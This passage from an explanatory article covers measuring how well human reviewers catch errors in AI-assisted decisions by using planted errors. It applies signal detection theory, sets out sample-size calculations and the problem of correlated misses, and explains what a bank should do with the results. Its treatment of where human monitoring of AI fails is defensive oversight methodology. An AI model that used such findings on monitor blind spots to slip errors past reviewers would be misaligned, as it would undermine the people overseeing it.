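Planted errors can also improve the performance they are meant to measure by making errors less rare. Airports use them partly for this reason, but the catch rate may fall once the test stops.

### Poor discrimination or reluctance to object

A low catch rate can mean that a reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones, or that she can but rarely objects. *Signal detection theory*, developed in the 1950s for tasks such as reading radar screens, distinguishes these two cases.

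Signal detection theory assumes that every output looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs look worse on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects when an output looks worse than a level she has set. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, so it is larger for reviewers who are better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. The *criterion* is the level at which she objects, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive criterion means she is reluctant to object.

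*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false override rate)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, using a spreadsheet's inverse normal function. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 10% of correct outputs. The *z* values are 0.84 and −1.28, so her *d′* is 2.1 and her criterion is 0.2. A year later she catches 50% and wrongly overrides 2%, which gives *z* values of 0 and −2.05. Her *d′* is still about 2.1, but her criterion has risen to 1.0. She can tell errors from correct outputs almost as well as before, but she needs much stronger evidence before she overrides an output.

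The false override rate is what reveals this. The table shows three ways in which the same catch rate could fall from 80% to 50%:

| | Catch rate | False override rate | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| She has become reluctant to object | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Her mind wanders and she approves three cases in eight without looking | 50% | 6% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
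| She has become worse at recognising errors | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Training reviewers to recognise errors suits the case in the last row. If a reviewer is reluctant to override the system, her employer should first look at what happens to people who object and how often reviewers see a real error. Training won't change much if every override leads to an argument with a manager.

Research on rare targets supports this order. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to discriminate hardly changed. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons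 lacked the necessary data, but the direction of the shift is hard to doubt.

Incentives can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets, though frequency mattered more than reward. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce misses in seven ways, including slowing people's responses and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people had simply become more willing to report a target.

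*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, offers a rival explanation: lapses of attention. The remedy for these is breaks or rotation instead of new incentives. An organisation can check for lapses by looking for the pattern in the third row of the table, in which catches and false overrides fall by the same proportion.

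The kind of feedback may also matter. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every case whether they were right. When errors are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was wrong, so people may learn to stop expecting errors. Telling reviewers only about the planted errors they missed might avoid this. In some tasks where people classify things one at a time without feedback, they do the opposite. As a category becomes rare, they start to count milder cases as part of it. Someone who reviews decisions for unfairness might do the same, so an organisation shouldn't assume that results from X-rays apply to all reviews.

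The calculation of *d′* also assumes that impressions of wrong outputs vary as much as impressions of correct ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* questions this assumption for airport screening and favours a related measure that allows impressions of bags with threats to vary more. If the same holds for the reviewer above, becoming stricter would have reduced her catch rate only to about 65%. The further fall to 50% would mean she had become worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, so she would need both better incentives and practice.

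*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to how people who oversee AI detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. It is harder to test whether people catch unfair outputs. Before a company can count how many unfair rankings its recruiters catch, it has to agree on which rankings are unfair, and a single ranking may look reasonable when seen alone.

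A stricter criterion can be a sensible adaptation to a job in which errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. At first, the reviewer corrects eight of the errors and overrides 99 correct outputs. A year later, she corrects five and overrides about 20. The old criterion is better only if a missed error does more than about 26 times as much harm as a false override.

### How many planted errors are enough

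Small tests give very uncertain results. Each reviewer or team in this table catches 80% of the planted errors:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Quadrupling the number of planted errors roughly halves the uncertainty in the estimated catch rate. A hundred is enough to show that a check works fairly well, but not to compare two designs that differ slightly. An organisation needs about 290 planted errors before a change to the check and another 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%.

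A reviewer who catches all 60 planted errors in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 5%. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of planted errors. Showing that she misses fewer than one in 100 would therefore take about 300 planted errors with no misses.

The intervals are also valid only if the results are independent. If 100 errors are split among ten reviewers who differ widely in skill, the table's intervals are too narrow. Ten errors are also far too few to judge any one reviewer. Even if all ten reviewers have a true catch rate of 80%, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them catches six or fewer. A manager who sent the lowest scorer for retraining would often be reacting to chance.

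*d′* has its own margin of error, about a third of a unit in either direction with 100 planted errors and 500 verified correct outputs. That is precise enough to tell the reluctant reviewer's 2.1 from the 1.3 of someone who can no longer recognise errors, but not to tell it from 1.9.

### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because the same errors may be hard for both. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but more if they tend to miss the same ones.

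Researchers who study visual search distinguish random misses from deterministic ones, which happen because something about the case makes the target hard to find. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) explain in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* that a person who sees the same picture again will probably repeat a deterministic miss. A second look therefore helps mainly with random misses.

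Which kind is more common depends on the task. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) found that when people searched for a letter T among Ls, their misses were largely random, and missing a T once tended not to change the chance of missing it again. Misses of a wrongful freeze may be less random. If the only evidence of the builder's work is a message filed under another account, every employee who searches the usual place will miss it.

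To measure the overlap, the organisation gives both reviewers the same planted errors and keeps each from seeing the other's answers. Suppose it plants 100:

| | Second reviewer catches | Second reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches | 72 | 8 |
| First reviewer misses | 8 | 12 |

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 of 100 errors. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 96. But if the second catches only 8 of the 20 errors that the first misses, or 40%, together they catch 88. The same comparison works for a person and a machine. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught an even smaller share of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed than of dangerous commands in general.

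This measurement needs a large test because it uses only the errors the first reviewer missed. With only 20 misses, the true rate behind the measured 40% could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If the first reviewer misses one error in five, the organisation has to plant about 500 errors to get 100 misses.

If the two reviewers miss mostly the same errors, a third who sees the same information won't add much. The organisation should examine the errors both missed and ask what information would have exposed them. It might then, for example, let the second reviewer phone the customer instead of rereading the file.

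### Acting on the results

An organisation should decide before the test which results would lead it to keep, change or abandon the check. Otherwise, a manager who has just hired reviewers can find a reason to be satisfied with almost any result. No official pass mark exists, and standards for testing compliance with the AI Act's oversight rules were still in development when Langer, Lazar and Baum wrote about them.

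The bank should keep the check if even the low end of the interval meets the required catch rate. Suppose that 2% of proposed freezes are wrongful and the employee rejects 1% of the justified ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the override formula requires him to catch at least 49% of the wrongful freezes. If he catches 80 out of 100 in the test, his true rate is probably at least 71%, so the bank should keep the check. If he catches 55, his true rate could be as low as 45%, so the bank should continue the test.

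The bank should redesign the check if the employee falls short for a reason it can fix. If he can tell the system's errors from its correct outputs but rarely objects, the bank can change his targets and stop disciplining people for reasonable mistakes. If he can't tell them apart, he needs better information or more practice. Langer and colleagues' report on the Dagstuhl seminar says organisations can achieve effective oversight only through repeated evaluation, and suggests comparing different designs. The bank could give a new screen to a random half of its employees and plant the same errors for both halves.

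The bank should *move the person* to another point in the process if he can only recognise the errors there. For example, the employee may be unable to identify a wrongful freeze from the file but able to do so within a minute of speaking to the customer. The bank might then let the software impose short freezes on its own and have him answer calls from the people affected. It would need to test that arrangement separately, by having colleagues pose as customers with wrongly frozen accounts and time how long he takes to release the accounts.

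If none of this works, the bank should *stop claiming the check as a safeguard*. Suppose the software proposes 100 wrongful freezes a month and the bank's risk assessment assumes that employees stop 90 of them. If the test shows that they stop 15, the bank has to raise the assessment's figure from 10 wrongful freezes a month to 85, and improve the software or use it less. The EDPS warns that adding a person should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The bank may still want employees to listen to customers and explain decisions, but it shouldn't count them as protection against wrongful freezes.

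Before removing the employees altogether, the bank should try doing without them on a small scale, because they may do useful things that the test with planted errors didn't measure, such as reporting a new fault in the software. For several months, it could let a random tenth of the smallest freezes take effect without review, give customers a quick way to get them lifted, and count the justified complaints. If these are clearly more common among the unreviewed freezes than the reviewed ones, the employees were catching something that the test missed.
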